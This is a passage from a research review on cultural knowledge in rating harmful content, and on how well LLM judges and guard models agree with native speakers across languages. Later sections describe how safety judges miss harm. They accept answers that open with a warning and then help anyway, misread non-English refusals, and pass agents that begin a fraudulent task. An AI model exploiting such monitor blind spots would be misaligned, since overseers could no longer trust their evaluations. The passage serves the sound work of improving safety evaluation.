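One comment compared a situation to the Northwest Youth League ruling the country. Both students realized from the unfamiliar name that they were missing something, so they said they didn't know and asked for information about the league, an anticommunist paramilitary group of the 1940s. Another comment called for rooting out "pro-Japanese collaborators", and the students confidently marked it as offensive because of the phrase "root out". The Korean annotators had labeled it inoffensive, because the collaborators are people who served Japanese colonial rule and condemning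 them is widely accepted in Korea. The students' reaction would have been right for the Kenyan speeches about uprooting "spots". To tell the two cases apart, a rater has to know who is to be uprooted and what happened to them before.

The study used sixteen hand-picked comments, so it can't provide an error rate for ordinary moderation, and the translations may have removed some clues. It is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes outsiders make. An "I don't know" button would help when raters realize they are missing context, as with the league, but not when they don't, as with the collaborators.

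A much larger study, *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), found that outsiders more often err toward false alarms. Its 828 raters, all in the United States, judged 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. Three raters from the group concerned and three from outside it judged how toxic each post would be to that group. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Overall, outsiders were more likely to call a post toxic, especially if it was about women, LGBTQ+ people or Jewish people. For posts about Asians, however, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian raters saw.

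Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become especially alert to hostility toward some of these groups. That is plausible, and would mean that the direction of outsiders' errors depends partly on which harms their own society has taught them to look for. Giving the raters more context did not reliably help. When the researchers included the comments before and after each post, disagreement fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for posts about the other six groups.

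The study has limits as a test of cultural knowledge. The posts came from a collection of machine-written statements, and a language model wrote the added comments, so the material probably contains few local codes like the Chicago hand signs. The groups are also very broad, so someone who identifies as Asian in an American survey may know nothing about the particular Asian community a post insults.

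False alarms were also the main complaint about Facebook's handling of Arabic posts. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) gathered 448 posts that Facebook had deleted, mostly about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They had 10 Arab raters judge whether each post broke Facebook's rules and whether they personally thought it should come down. Raters found no violation in about 60% of the judgments and favored leaving the post up in 71%. So in at least one judgment in ten, the rater thought a post broke the rules but should stay. The bare verdicts on the Knin film could not show this kind of disagreement with a rule.

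These percentages probably overstate how often Facebook was wrong. Users supplied the posts, and people are more likely to submit deletions they resent. The raters may also have shared the posters' political sympathies. Because Magdy and colleagues looked only at deleted posts, their figures don't cover harmful Arabic posts that Facebook left up.

All these comparisons treat the community's judgment as the standard, but communities are often divided. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, a 2026 paper on reclaimed slurs, argues that comparing insiders with outsiders obscures the differences among insiders, as if all people of color experienced hate speech in the same way. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), raters labeled emotions in tweets, some in African American English. Their agreement averaged a kappa of only 0.32, although insiders and outsiders also differed as groups. Frey and colleagues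 had just two readers, whose interpretations sometimes conflicted because their experiences differed. The researchers recorded both interpretations and did not look for a single correct one. A company deciding whether to remove a post can't act on both, so it also has to decide whose interpretation to follow.

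## Telling missing knowledge from different values

When two raters disagree about whether a post is harmful, one may lack a fact the other has, or both may know the same facts and weigh them differently. Suppose a rater in Toronto sees nothing wrong with the senator's request to get rid of the "spots", and a rater in Eldoret calls it a threat. The rater in Toronto has never heard of the evictions and would probably change her mind if someone told her about them. Now suppose two raters in Eldoret both recognize the threat, but one wants the platform to delete the speech and the other thinks voters should see what their politicians say. Telling them about the 1992 evictions wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because both already remember them.

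Only the rater in Toronto is a weak overseer. A company that treats every disagreement as an error will end up correcting people for having different values from its own. But if it attributes every disagreement to values, it will regard the Chicago students' failure to recognize gang signs as a perspective to respect, and will have no reason to teach them the signs.

Psychologists have long separated these two causes. In *The Development of Perspective Taking*, Dixon and Moore (1990) studied how children work out other people's moral judgments of a misbehaving boy, and distinguished the information a person has from the weight the person gives it. Research on data labeling draws a slightly different line. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" if it comes from fixable problems such as inattention or unclear instructions, and "signal" if it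 comes from raters' beliefs and experiences. Missing cultural knowledge fits this scheme awkwardly, because it comes from a rater's experience but is also fixable. A taxonomy summarized in *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) groups missing information with noise, which seems right for the rater in Toronto.

### How much a rater's background predicts

If disagreements mostly followed cultural lines, a company could at least guess their cause from where the raters live. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 fluent English speakers in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 items, mostly social media comments, on a scale from 0 to 4.

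Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and a group of East and Southeast Asian countries (both 0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. But ratings varied far more within regions than between them. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. Part of the individual share probably has little to do with morality, since some people simply give higher ratings than others.

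The participants also completed a questionnaire about six kinds of moral concern. Two of these helped explain the regional differences: care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination). A person who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for purity. The country averages for these two concerns had no significant effect of their own.

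Davani and colleagues treat offensiveness as a moral judgment, and these results give that view some support. However, the researchers did not check whether participants understood the comments. Someone in Hanoi might give a comment a low score because she finds it tolerable or because she has never come across the insult. Half the participants received a written definition of extremely offensive language, which narrowed the regional differences but did not remove them. Such a definition can clarify the word "offensive" without explaining what a particular insult refers to.

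*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) compared groups within a single pool of 630 raters, who judged about 1,000 AI-generated images. The pool covered 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. The differences between broad groups were small. The probability that a woman rated an image as more harmful than a man did was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and only 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. Narrower groups were more distinctive. The ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with people outside it was about 1.1 for Black raters as a whole but 1.38 for the youngest Black raters.

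Five raters trained in safety policy also judged each image. For about 25% of the images, most of these experts chose "safe" while the diverse raters found the image unsafe, and the two groups differed most over stereotypes. By contrast, in DICES, an earlier study of text, the experts called more items unsafe than the diverse raters did. The experts may have missed some of the stereotypes, noticed them but thought them trivial, or noticed them but found that the policy did not cover them. Rastogi and colleagues suspect gaps in the policy, which would make this another case like the Knin cartoon.

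Each rater had answered two questions about every image: how harmful they found it themselves, and how harmful other people would find it. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, examined the difference between the answers. They probably used the same set of ratings, so their results don't independently confirm the earlier ones. The average scores, from 0 to 4, were:

| | Harm to self | Harm to others |
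|---|---|---|
| Black raters | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| White raters | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

Black and White raters differed by 0.39 points when rating their own reactions to the images, but by only 0.19 when rating how other people would react. The corresponding gaps between women and men were 0.21 and 0.08. How other people will react is a factual question, and the groups came closer to agreeing about it. This suggests that they had a fairly similar idea of what upsets people, and that much of the difference was in how strongly the images affected the raters themselves.

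Wang and colleagues also tested whether raters were reacting mainly to pictures of people like themselves. They removed 350 sexual or gender-related images from the comparison of women and men, and 200 images about race or nationality from the comparison of White and non-White raters. The groups still differed by nearly the same amount in the gap between "self" and "others". This is mild evidence that knowledge doesn't explain the difference, because knowing the stereotypes about one's own group should matter most for pictures of that group.

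Background predicted even less in *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). One hundred raters scored the harmfulness of 150 possible requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline requests, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. Features of the requests explained 27.3% of the variance in scores. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. Some traits made raters slightly more sensitive to particular kinds of harm, with interaction coefficients of around 0.03. Li and colleagues point out that the design kept the traits' share low, because the requests varied much more than the raters did.

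A company therefore can't tell why two raters disagree about a post from their nationality, ethnicity or politics. None of these studies measured what the raters knew, so their results don't show how much of the disagreement comes from missing knowledge and how much from different values.

### Supplying the fact and asking again

A more direct method is for the company to record the rater's verdict, supply the missing fact, and ask for a second verdict. It should preferably state the fact without saying what follows from it, for example, "In 1992 people used this word for communities that were later driven out of the Rift Valley." If the verdict changes, the rater was probably missing that fact; otherwise, the disagreement may be about values. The company should run the same procedure on the rater who saw a harm, since false alarms can also come from ignorance.

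Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They had noticed that in a widely used collection of about 25,000 labeled tweets, the more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more likely raters were to have called it offensive, with a correlation of 0.42. Some of these labels were probably mistaken. In that dialect, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday", and a rater who doesn't know this may take it as an insult.

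The researchers took 1,351 tweets and collected five ratings of each tweet under each of three conditions. A control group of 110 workers saw only the tweet. A second group, of 143, also saw a note giving the dialect that an AI system had detected. A third, of 81, saw a note about the author's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. All three groups answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. For the tweets in African American English, the shares of "yes" answers were:

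| | Could offend anyone | Offensive to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| With note on dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| With note on race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both notes significantly reduced how often workers thought a tweet could offend anyone. Only the note on race significantly affected whether the tweet offended the workers themselves.

With the dialect note, the share of "yes" answers fell by a little over a fifth. A drop is roughly what one would expect if some workers had lacked knowledge. Whether a phrase could offend anyone depends on how people use and hear it, so a worker who learns that it is ordinary in the author's dialect has a good reason to answer differently.

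But the instructions that came with the notes told workers that certain words "are considered harmless in African American English", which is close to telling them the answer. They also warned that workers whose responses were "very different from what we're looking for" might get fewer tasks in future. A worker could have lowered her ratings just to comply. Sap and colleagues also raise the possibility that workers did not want to seem prejudiced. This motive would probably be strongest when the note mentioned race, which was the only condition in which the workers' own reactions changed significantly.

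The experiment also used different workers in each condition, so it shows how the average rating changed but not which people changed their minds. No speakers of the dialect supplied reference labels for the same tweets. The sample deliberately included tweets that earlier datasets had labeled toxic, and some may have been truly abusive. If the notes lowered the ratings of those tweets too, they led workers to miss real abuse as well as raise fewer false alarms. Ignorance very likely explains some of the 9-point drop, but this design can't show how much.

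### Beliefs that a note would not change

Two years later, some of the same researchers asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their attitudes (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021, *Annotators with Attitudes*). Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people, including "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", which people can understand without knowing any coded language or local history.

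Raters nevertheless differed widely in how racist they found the five posts, and those who scored higher on a standard scale of racist beliefs found them less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale accounted for about a third of the variation between raters. The rater's own race mattered much less. Black raters gave the posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.59 from White raters, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

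This is a much stronger relationship than Li and colleagues found for any general trait. The two results are compatible because Sap and colleagues compared beliefs about race with average ratings of five posts about race, while Li and colleagues used general traits to predict individual ratings of requests on many subjects. Sap and colleagues' second study used 173 raters, a more varied set of 571 posts and a single question to measure each attitude. Racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings in that study, but less strongly.

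Five of the original 15 posts were in African American English. For these posts, scores on the scale of racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating the posts as racist, and no significant relationship with finding them offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) repeats both findings side by side, as if raters with racist beliefs excused prejudice and penalized the dialect to a similar extent, but the evidence that they excused prejudice is far stronger. However, the five dialect posts contained no swearing, so raters had less to misread than they would in a phrase like "his ass".

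The raters who excused the post about doctors differed in their factual beliefs as well as their values. The scale covers denial of racial inequality as well as resentment toward minorities, and whether inequality exists is a question of fact, so some of these raters were mistaken about the world. But their mistake differs from that of a rater who has never heard of the Rift Valley evictions. Most American adults have heard that racial inequality exists, and those who reject the claim are unlikely to accept it because a labeling task mentions it. A company that wants different ratings would probably have to choose different raters.

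### What the test cannot decide

A rater who changes their answer after being told a fact may only be deferring to whoever supplied it. One way to check is to include posts whose rating the fact should not change. A rater who has understood the note about dialect should become more lenient toward "I saw his ass yesterday" but not toward a shooting threat in the same dialect. A rater who is only deferring will probably become more lenient toward both. Asking raters what a post means before asking for a verdict, as with the Knin film, would also help.

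Notes can also backfire. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that information about an author's race or dialect sometimes strengthens raters' biases instead of reducing them. A rater who distrusts Black people may judge a post more harshly on learning that its author is Black, which would change the verdict without improving the rater's understanding of the post.

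An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. The rater may not believe the note, or may need several facts at once. Someone who learned only that Serbs fled on tractors could still fail to see what the rats in the Knin cartoon stood for. The fact may also be true but irrelevant to the rater's judgment. One image in the study by Wang and colleagues came from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping". Raters could read the prompt, yet 28 of them gave violence as a reason the image was harmful. One commented that people without the explanation would think the stains were blood, which is a reasonable prediction from someone who knew they were paint.

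The test also requires someone to notice that a fact is missing. Chen and Zhang (2023) tried to automate this step in *Judgment Sieve*. Their raters marked a range on a toxicity scale instead of a single point. A wide range means the rater is unsure, which the researchers call ambiguity. Raters disagree if their ranges overlap less than they would by chance. The system looks for more context when a post is ambiguous, and asks people to discuss the post and write a guideline when raters disagree.

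Chen and Zhang tested the idea on 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, first hiding and then showing the comment that each one replied to. Among the most ambiguous tenth, only about five comments, the added context reduced ambiguity by 25.7%. Some of that drop may have been chance, because extreme scores tend to move toward the average when measured again. Giving context for every comment increased disagreement by 3.54%. This increase is small but plausible, because once people understand a remark, they may discover that they disagree about it.

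The context in this study was the rest of a conversation, not a community's history. Raters mark a wide range only when they sense that something is missing, so it has the same limit as the "I don't know" option in the Korean study. The rater in Toronto would mark a narrow range at the harmless end of the scale. If a rater from Eldoret took part, the system would detect the disagreement and send the post to discussion, where the Eldoret rater could explain the word.

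Giving a rater missing facts is riskier when only the AI system under review has them. If she accepts whatever the system tells her, she is in effect letting it grade its own work, and her second judgment would look the same whether she had learned something or deferred to the system.

### Keeping the disagreement or settling on one answer

Many researchers now think that datasets should preserve raters' disagreements. If seven raters find a post harmless and three find it threatening, the usual majority vote labels it harmless. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) argues that disagreements about hate speech can come from raters' different value systems, in which case the vote discards a legitimate view. *NUTMEG* (2025) raises the same objection to systems that give dissenting raters less weight. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) also argues that, for subjective tasks, data that keeps the disagreements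 may better reflect the population and produce more robust models.

One argument for a single answer is that a post must either stay up or come down. Chen and Zhang accept that people have legitimate differences but note that making a decision often requires reducing the uncertainty. Another argument is consistency, which was Meta's main reason for telling moderators to apply the letter of its rules. Users can reasonably complain if identical posts are treated differently depending on who reviewed them. There is also a moral objection to keeping every rater's view. If a third of the variation in ratings of anti-Black posts follows the raters' racist beliefs, a dataset that keeps every view includes those beliefs as one more perspective.

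Research on scalable oversight usually assumes that each question has a single correct answer, because it needs some way to score the overseer. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, two AI consultants propose different answers, and the judge succeeds by choosing the one that matches the ground truth. This setup works for the question of what "madoadoa" meant in 1992, but not when two people in Eldoret agree on the meaning and disagree about whether to delete the speech.

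Defenders of disagreement reply that a single standard usually comes from whoever writes the instructions. It also may not remove the errors. Sap and colleagues note in their later study that raters for several hate speech datasets received detailed definitions, and that raters for some datasets were chosen for their liberal views. These measures could have made the ratings more uniform, yet researchers still found bias against African American English in some of the datasets.

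Preserving disagreement between raters does not explain why they disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of more than 110 papers that generally favors keeping disagreement, acknowledges that the observed differences may reflect confusion and fatigue as well as real perspectives. *NUTMEG* offers a compromise method that estimates a separate correct answer for each group of raters and filters out individual mistakes within the group. This keeps a minority from being outvoted, but it would also keep mistakes that come from ignorance shared by a whole group. Applied to the Chicago tweets with the students as one group, it would probably label the photographs with gang signs harmless "for students". The method also requires the relevant groups to be specified in advance, and the results from 21 countries suggest that nationality would be a poor way to define them.

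A better approach would be to fill in missing knowledge first and preserve whatever disagreement is left. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, built a procedure that could help. They put workers who disagreed about a text into groups of three, with one dissenter in each, and had them discuss it in writing. Each worker then gave a final answer privately and could choose "irresolvable" if they thought the case had no settled answer. Workers also picked reasons for the disagreement from a list that included missing context, a need for expertise, and dependence on personal taste.

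A company that stored these reasons with the labels would learn more than it could from the votes alone. In the Eldoret case, it could require all raters to use the same answer to the historical question of what the word had meant, and record separately whether each rater wanted the speech deleted. But the discussion would have to include someone who knew the history.

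## How accurate judge models are across languages

A model that judges English well may do much worse in Swahili. The rater in Toronto has never heard of the Rift Valley evictions, while a large language model was probably trained on many accounts of them, but it may still miss the threat in a Swahili sentence about "spots". Researchers can check a model's accuracy in a language by having native speakers judge the same answers.

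### How a judge model works

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used a judge model in a typical way, to compare how safely ten language models respond in 12 South Asian languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrote 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and health, and native speakers translated them. The models produced 60,000 answers, too many for people to read, so GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged them. It received each prompt and answer with a short set of definitions, and returned one of four labels ("safe", "unsafe", "refusal" or "ambiguous") with a brief explanation.

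Other judges score an answer on a scale or pick the better of two answers. Some guard models give a probability that a text is harmful, and the operator chooses the threshold for flagging it. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

To validate a judge model, researchers have people label a sample of the answers it judged, ideally without seeing its verdicts, and calculate how often the people and the model agree. The result applies only to the languages and kinds of content in the sample. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of how researchers use judge models outside English, the 2023 study that introduced the term "LLM-as-a-judge" found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, but the study tested it in English.

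A judge's agreement in English may not carry over to other languages, partly because it has seen much less text in most of them and is more likely to misread an answer. The cues it relies on can also differ between languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Farsi. English refusals usually open with a phrase like "I cannot", but Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt refusal can seem impolite. The judge detected Farsi refusals only when they came at the start of the answer.

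The correct verdict can also depend on the place or the translation. One prompt tested whether a model would help a user infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Cantonese annotator was judging answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright had expired. In another case, a translator turned an English request to "forge" handwriting into a Malay request to "copy" it, so a judge that gave both versions the same verdict would have been wrong about one of them.

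### Validation that stops at English

The survey's search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language technology research, found 650 papers that mentioned judge models in their titles or abstracts. Only 49 of these also used a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource", and 33 of the 49 really used a language model to evaluate outputs. The search would have missed a paper that named only its language, such as Swahili, so it probably understates the amount of work. How the 33 papers checked their judges is more informative:

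| Check on the judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compared with people or existing correct labels in at least one language | 23 |
| Checked only for consistency with itself | 2 |
| No check | 8 |

For some papers in the first row, the "one language" was English, which makes the row less reassuring than it looks. In one study, researchers built a judge of conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese. Because a set of English ratings already existed, they compared the judge with human ratings only in English, the language where it was least likely to fail.

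Three of the eight papers that did not check their judges used them on low-resource languages. One used GPT-4o alone to judge Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's language coverage. Another used three commercial models to score answers in Yorùbá. The third covered 18 languages and treated the judge's preferences as the correct answers.

The papers also relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT models, which served as judges in 26 of the 33 and were the only judges in 10. If these models share a weakness in Nepali, repeating a study with another GPT model will not reveal it.

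Researchers who did check their judges in low-resource languages mostly found problems. The survey reports that Watts and colleagues (2024) found that judges agreed with people less in Bengali and Odia when scoring answers one at a time, and also agreed less on culturally specific answers. Hada and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed among themselves, especially in low-resource languages and those written in non-Latin scripts.

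Fu and Liu (2025) tested how consistent judges were across 25 languages. The survey reports an average Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of verdicts, of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect consistency. Consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages, and neither multilingual training nor a larger model directly improved it. If a judge changes its verdict when only the language of an answer changes, at least one of the verdicts must be wrong. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, though, because it could give the same wrong verdict in all 25 languages.

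### One judge in ten languages

Vij and colleagues report a much more direct test, run jointly by government AI institutes and agencies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, nonviolent crime and attempts to make a model break its instructions. Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered the prompts. A third model and human annotators both judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.

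The judge and the annotators disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). They disagreed in no more than 5% of cases in each of the other four languages (English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili).

The most common reason for these disagreements was that an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. One user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about testing its DNA. The model explained the condition the sample had to be in and advised the user to consult a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test. Recognizing this problem doesn't require local knowledge, and the judge made the same kind of mistake in English.

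Other errors depended more on language or place. The judge did not classify a Swahili answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal. In Farsi, a model declined to reveal defense secrets but then recommended messaging apps popular among Farsi speakers, such as Telegram, for passing on such information. The judge rated this acceptable. The Cantonese annotator complained that the judge ignored the regional context and was overconfident about whether something, such as an unfamiliar poem, was fictional.

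The judge also accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger called Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected a Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name, for implicitly endorsing illegal weapons. Vij and colleagues present this as possible bias, but it is only one pair of stories, and they may have differed in more than the name.

The Japanese team published enough detail to show what kind of errors the judge made. These are its verdicts on 800 answers, 400 from each model:

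| | Annotators: unacceptable | Annotators: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unacceptable | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| Judge: acceptable | 59 | 689 | 748 |
| Total | 111 | 689 | 800 |

The judge agreed with the annotators on 93% of the answers and never flagged an acceptable answer. But it caught only 47% of the unacceptable ones. A company could fairly safely use such a judge to find answers that need fixing, but not to confirm that the rest are acceptable.

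Even this may overstate the judge's accuracy. The Japanese annotators could see its verdicts as they worked and may have been less inclined to disagree when it had rated an answer unacceptable.

The ranking of the languages is also hard to interpret, because the headline rates appear to combine disagreements about acceptability with disagreements about refusals, and because the test sets differed. In the 800 Japanese answers, the judge and the annotators disagreed about acceptability 59 times and about refusals 159 times. The French team found 97% agreement on acceptability, so its discrepancy rate of 8.3% probably includes refusals too. The Cantonese and Farsi test sets left out the prompts that try to make a model break its instructions. Those prompts caused the most disagreement in every other language except English, so Cantonese might have ranked much worse with them included.

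The models also often answered in English. One did so for more than 75% of the Telugu prompts, and 62% of outputs in one of the Japanese team's tests were in English. Some of the "Telugu" verdicts therefore show how well the judge reads English. Farsi and Telugu each had only one annotator, so one person's unusual view of what is acceptable could have shifted the rate for a whole language. The four people who reviewed the answers in Korea often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading.

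Most of the prompts concerned crimes and rights that are similar in many countries. They did not test whether a judge would recognize a coded threat like the senator's, so the results probably overestimate how well this judge would handle culturally embedded harm.

### Judging what agents do

The same network of institutes then tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as email or a web browser. A judge has to follow an agent's whole sequence of reasoning and actions, so it has more chances to miss something. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two agents attempted 156 tasks involving fraud or sensitive information in each of nine languages. Two judge models and human annotators decided whether each attempt was safe. This time the organizers kept the judges' verdicts out of the annotators' main worksheet.

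Disagreement was much more common than in the earlier exercise. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives average disagreement rates of about 23% for the larger judge and 28% for the smaller one. The larger judge's rate ranged from 15% to 36% across languages, and the smaller judge's from 23% to 41%. The rates were generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The smaller judge's average was only five points worse, even though its developer claims support only for English.

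In most languages, the judges were more lenient than the human annotators. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. The annotators recognized the request as malicious, but the judges classified it as benign. In other cases, an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask for more details. The annotators counted this as a failure because the agent had begun to comply, while some judges passed it because the agent had not finished. One judge noted that the agent had started the task but still labeled the attempt an outright refusal.

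Mandarin was an exception, since both judges were stricter there than the annotators. An operator therefore can't correct for leniency by making a judge stricter by the same amount in every language. The Mandarin annotators may have been more lenient than the others, because each country's institute supplied its own annotators and people varied in how readily they saw harm.

The higher rates of disagreement don't necessarily mean that the judges were worse at recognizing unsafe behavior. The agents failed far more often than the chat models had, with average pass rates of about 46% and 23%, so a lenient judge could miss many more failures. A judge that misses half of all failures and never raises a false alarm will disagree with people about 7% of the time if 14% of the answers are bad, as in the Japanese data, but about 33% of the time if two-thirds are bad. A discrepancy rate is therefore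 a poor measure of a judge's recall unless the number of failures is also known.

### Five moderation systems in eleven languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, an October 2026 paper, separates these quantities better. Its test covers five systems: a list of offensive words, a classifier that scores toxicity, and three guard models. Two of the guard models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. The third, PolyGuard, has 7 billion parameters and was trained for 17 languages, including all 11 in the test.

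The test sentences come from HateCheck and its multilingual version, which experts and native speakers wrote or validated. Each language has about 140 examples of implicit hate, which demeans a group without using slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Each also has about 900 harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. In most languages, the guard models were tested on only a sample of these harmless sentences. A system that relies on individual words alone will struggle with both kinds. For example, "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless but contains a word that people also use as a slur.

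The researchers used AUC to measure how well each system ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones. They compared the systems with the native speakers who had originally labeled the sentences. These annotators gave yes-or-no answers, so the researchers calculated their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences they labeled correctly. Both measures are 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. The comparison slightly favors the systems, because AUC doesn't penalize a badly chosen threshold.

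In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system fell reliably short of the annotators. The word list and the toxicity classifier were close to guessing almost everywhere. The guard models did better, as these results for five of the languages show:

| | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Native-speaking annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
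| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Romanized Hindi | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Replacing the small guard model with either of the larger ones raised the average AUC in nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81, but made hardly any difference in Arabic or in romanized Hindi, which is Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, as many people write it online. The larger Qwen3Guard missed between 9% and 24% of the implicit hate in the nine languages, but 63% in Arabic and 77% in romanized Hindi. A company that switched to the larger model would raise its average accuracy, but also widen the gap in accuracy between the nine languages and these two.

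Native speakers had little trouble with the same Arabic and Hindi sentences, so the sentences were clear enough to judge. However, three of the four cases in which a system performed as well as the annotators were in French, where the annotators had marked 55% of the officially harmless sentences as hateful. The guard models did no better in French than in Spanish or Italian. They matched the annotators' performance in French because the annotators disagreed so much with the official labels.

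The toxicity classifier shows how the same threshold can produce different errors in different languages. Its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 58% of the harmless Portuguese sentences and missed 25% of the hateful ones, while in French it flagged 42% and missed 54%. The classifier barely separated hateful sentences from harmless ones in either language, but its scores ran higher in Portuguese, so Portuguese speakers got more false alarms and French speakers got less protection.

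These results warrant caution because the guard models' developers built them to check requests to a chatbot against a broad safety policy, not to moderate hate speech. PolyGuard, for instance, received each sentence as if a user had typed it to a chatbot that had not yet replied. This mismatch could explain many of the false alarms, since a chatbot policy may reasonably treat a quoted slur as risky. It explains the weakness in Arabic and Hindi less well, because it applied equally in every language.

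All three researchers also have ties to Tuteliq, a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behavior in conversations, and they argue in the paper that moderation should focus on behavior instead of vocabulary. They did not test a Tuteliq product, and they released their code and every system's verdicts, so others can check the numbers. Their conclusion that all five systems "still decide largely on form" is less certain than the accuracy figures, which don't depend on it. A system that falls 12 points short of native speakers in English may do so for other reasons, such as following a different policy.

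### Evidence in favor of judges

GPT-4o did fairly well as a judge in *IndicSafe*. Eighteen bilingual annotators labeled 3,000 of the answers, and their agreement with GPT-4o averaged a kappa of about 0.64, while their agreement with one another was only 0.67. By this measure, replacing a person with GPT-4o would hardly have changed agreement. People could not realistically have labeled the remaining 57,000 answers.

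Agreement was higher for instructions on how to do something dangerous or illegal (0.71) than for caste and gender discrimination or political manipulation (0.61 for both), as one would expect if judging discrimination and manipulation took more local knowledge. Agreement was lowest for deliberately tricky prompts (0.56), so ambiguity also matters.

A judge can reach a kappa of this size and still miss much of the harm. The Japanese results in the joint exercise work out to a kappa of 0.60, almost as high as GPT-4o's, although that judge missed more than half of the unacceptable answers. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked 400 of GPT-4o's verdicts and found 33 unsafe answers labeled safe and 15 harmless answers labeled unsafe. They don't say how many of the 400 answers were unsafe, but GPT-4o labeled 18.7% of all answers unsafe. If it did so at the same rate in this sample, it flagged about 75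 answers, about 60 of them correctly. Its recall would then have been about 65%, meaning it missed about a third of the unsafe answers.

The annotators may also have missed things. The researchers wrote the prompts in English, and their guidelines suggested that annotators use Google Translate when unsure. All the annotators were employees, who may be less familiar than other speakers with the slang or insults of particular communities.

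OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a newer judge, did better still. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used it to judge answers to harmful requests in ten languages. On a sample of 300 answers, it agreed with human evaluators with a kappa of 0.80 to 0.83. Three judges from different companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also agreed well with one another on 9,450 answers, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75.

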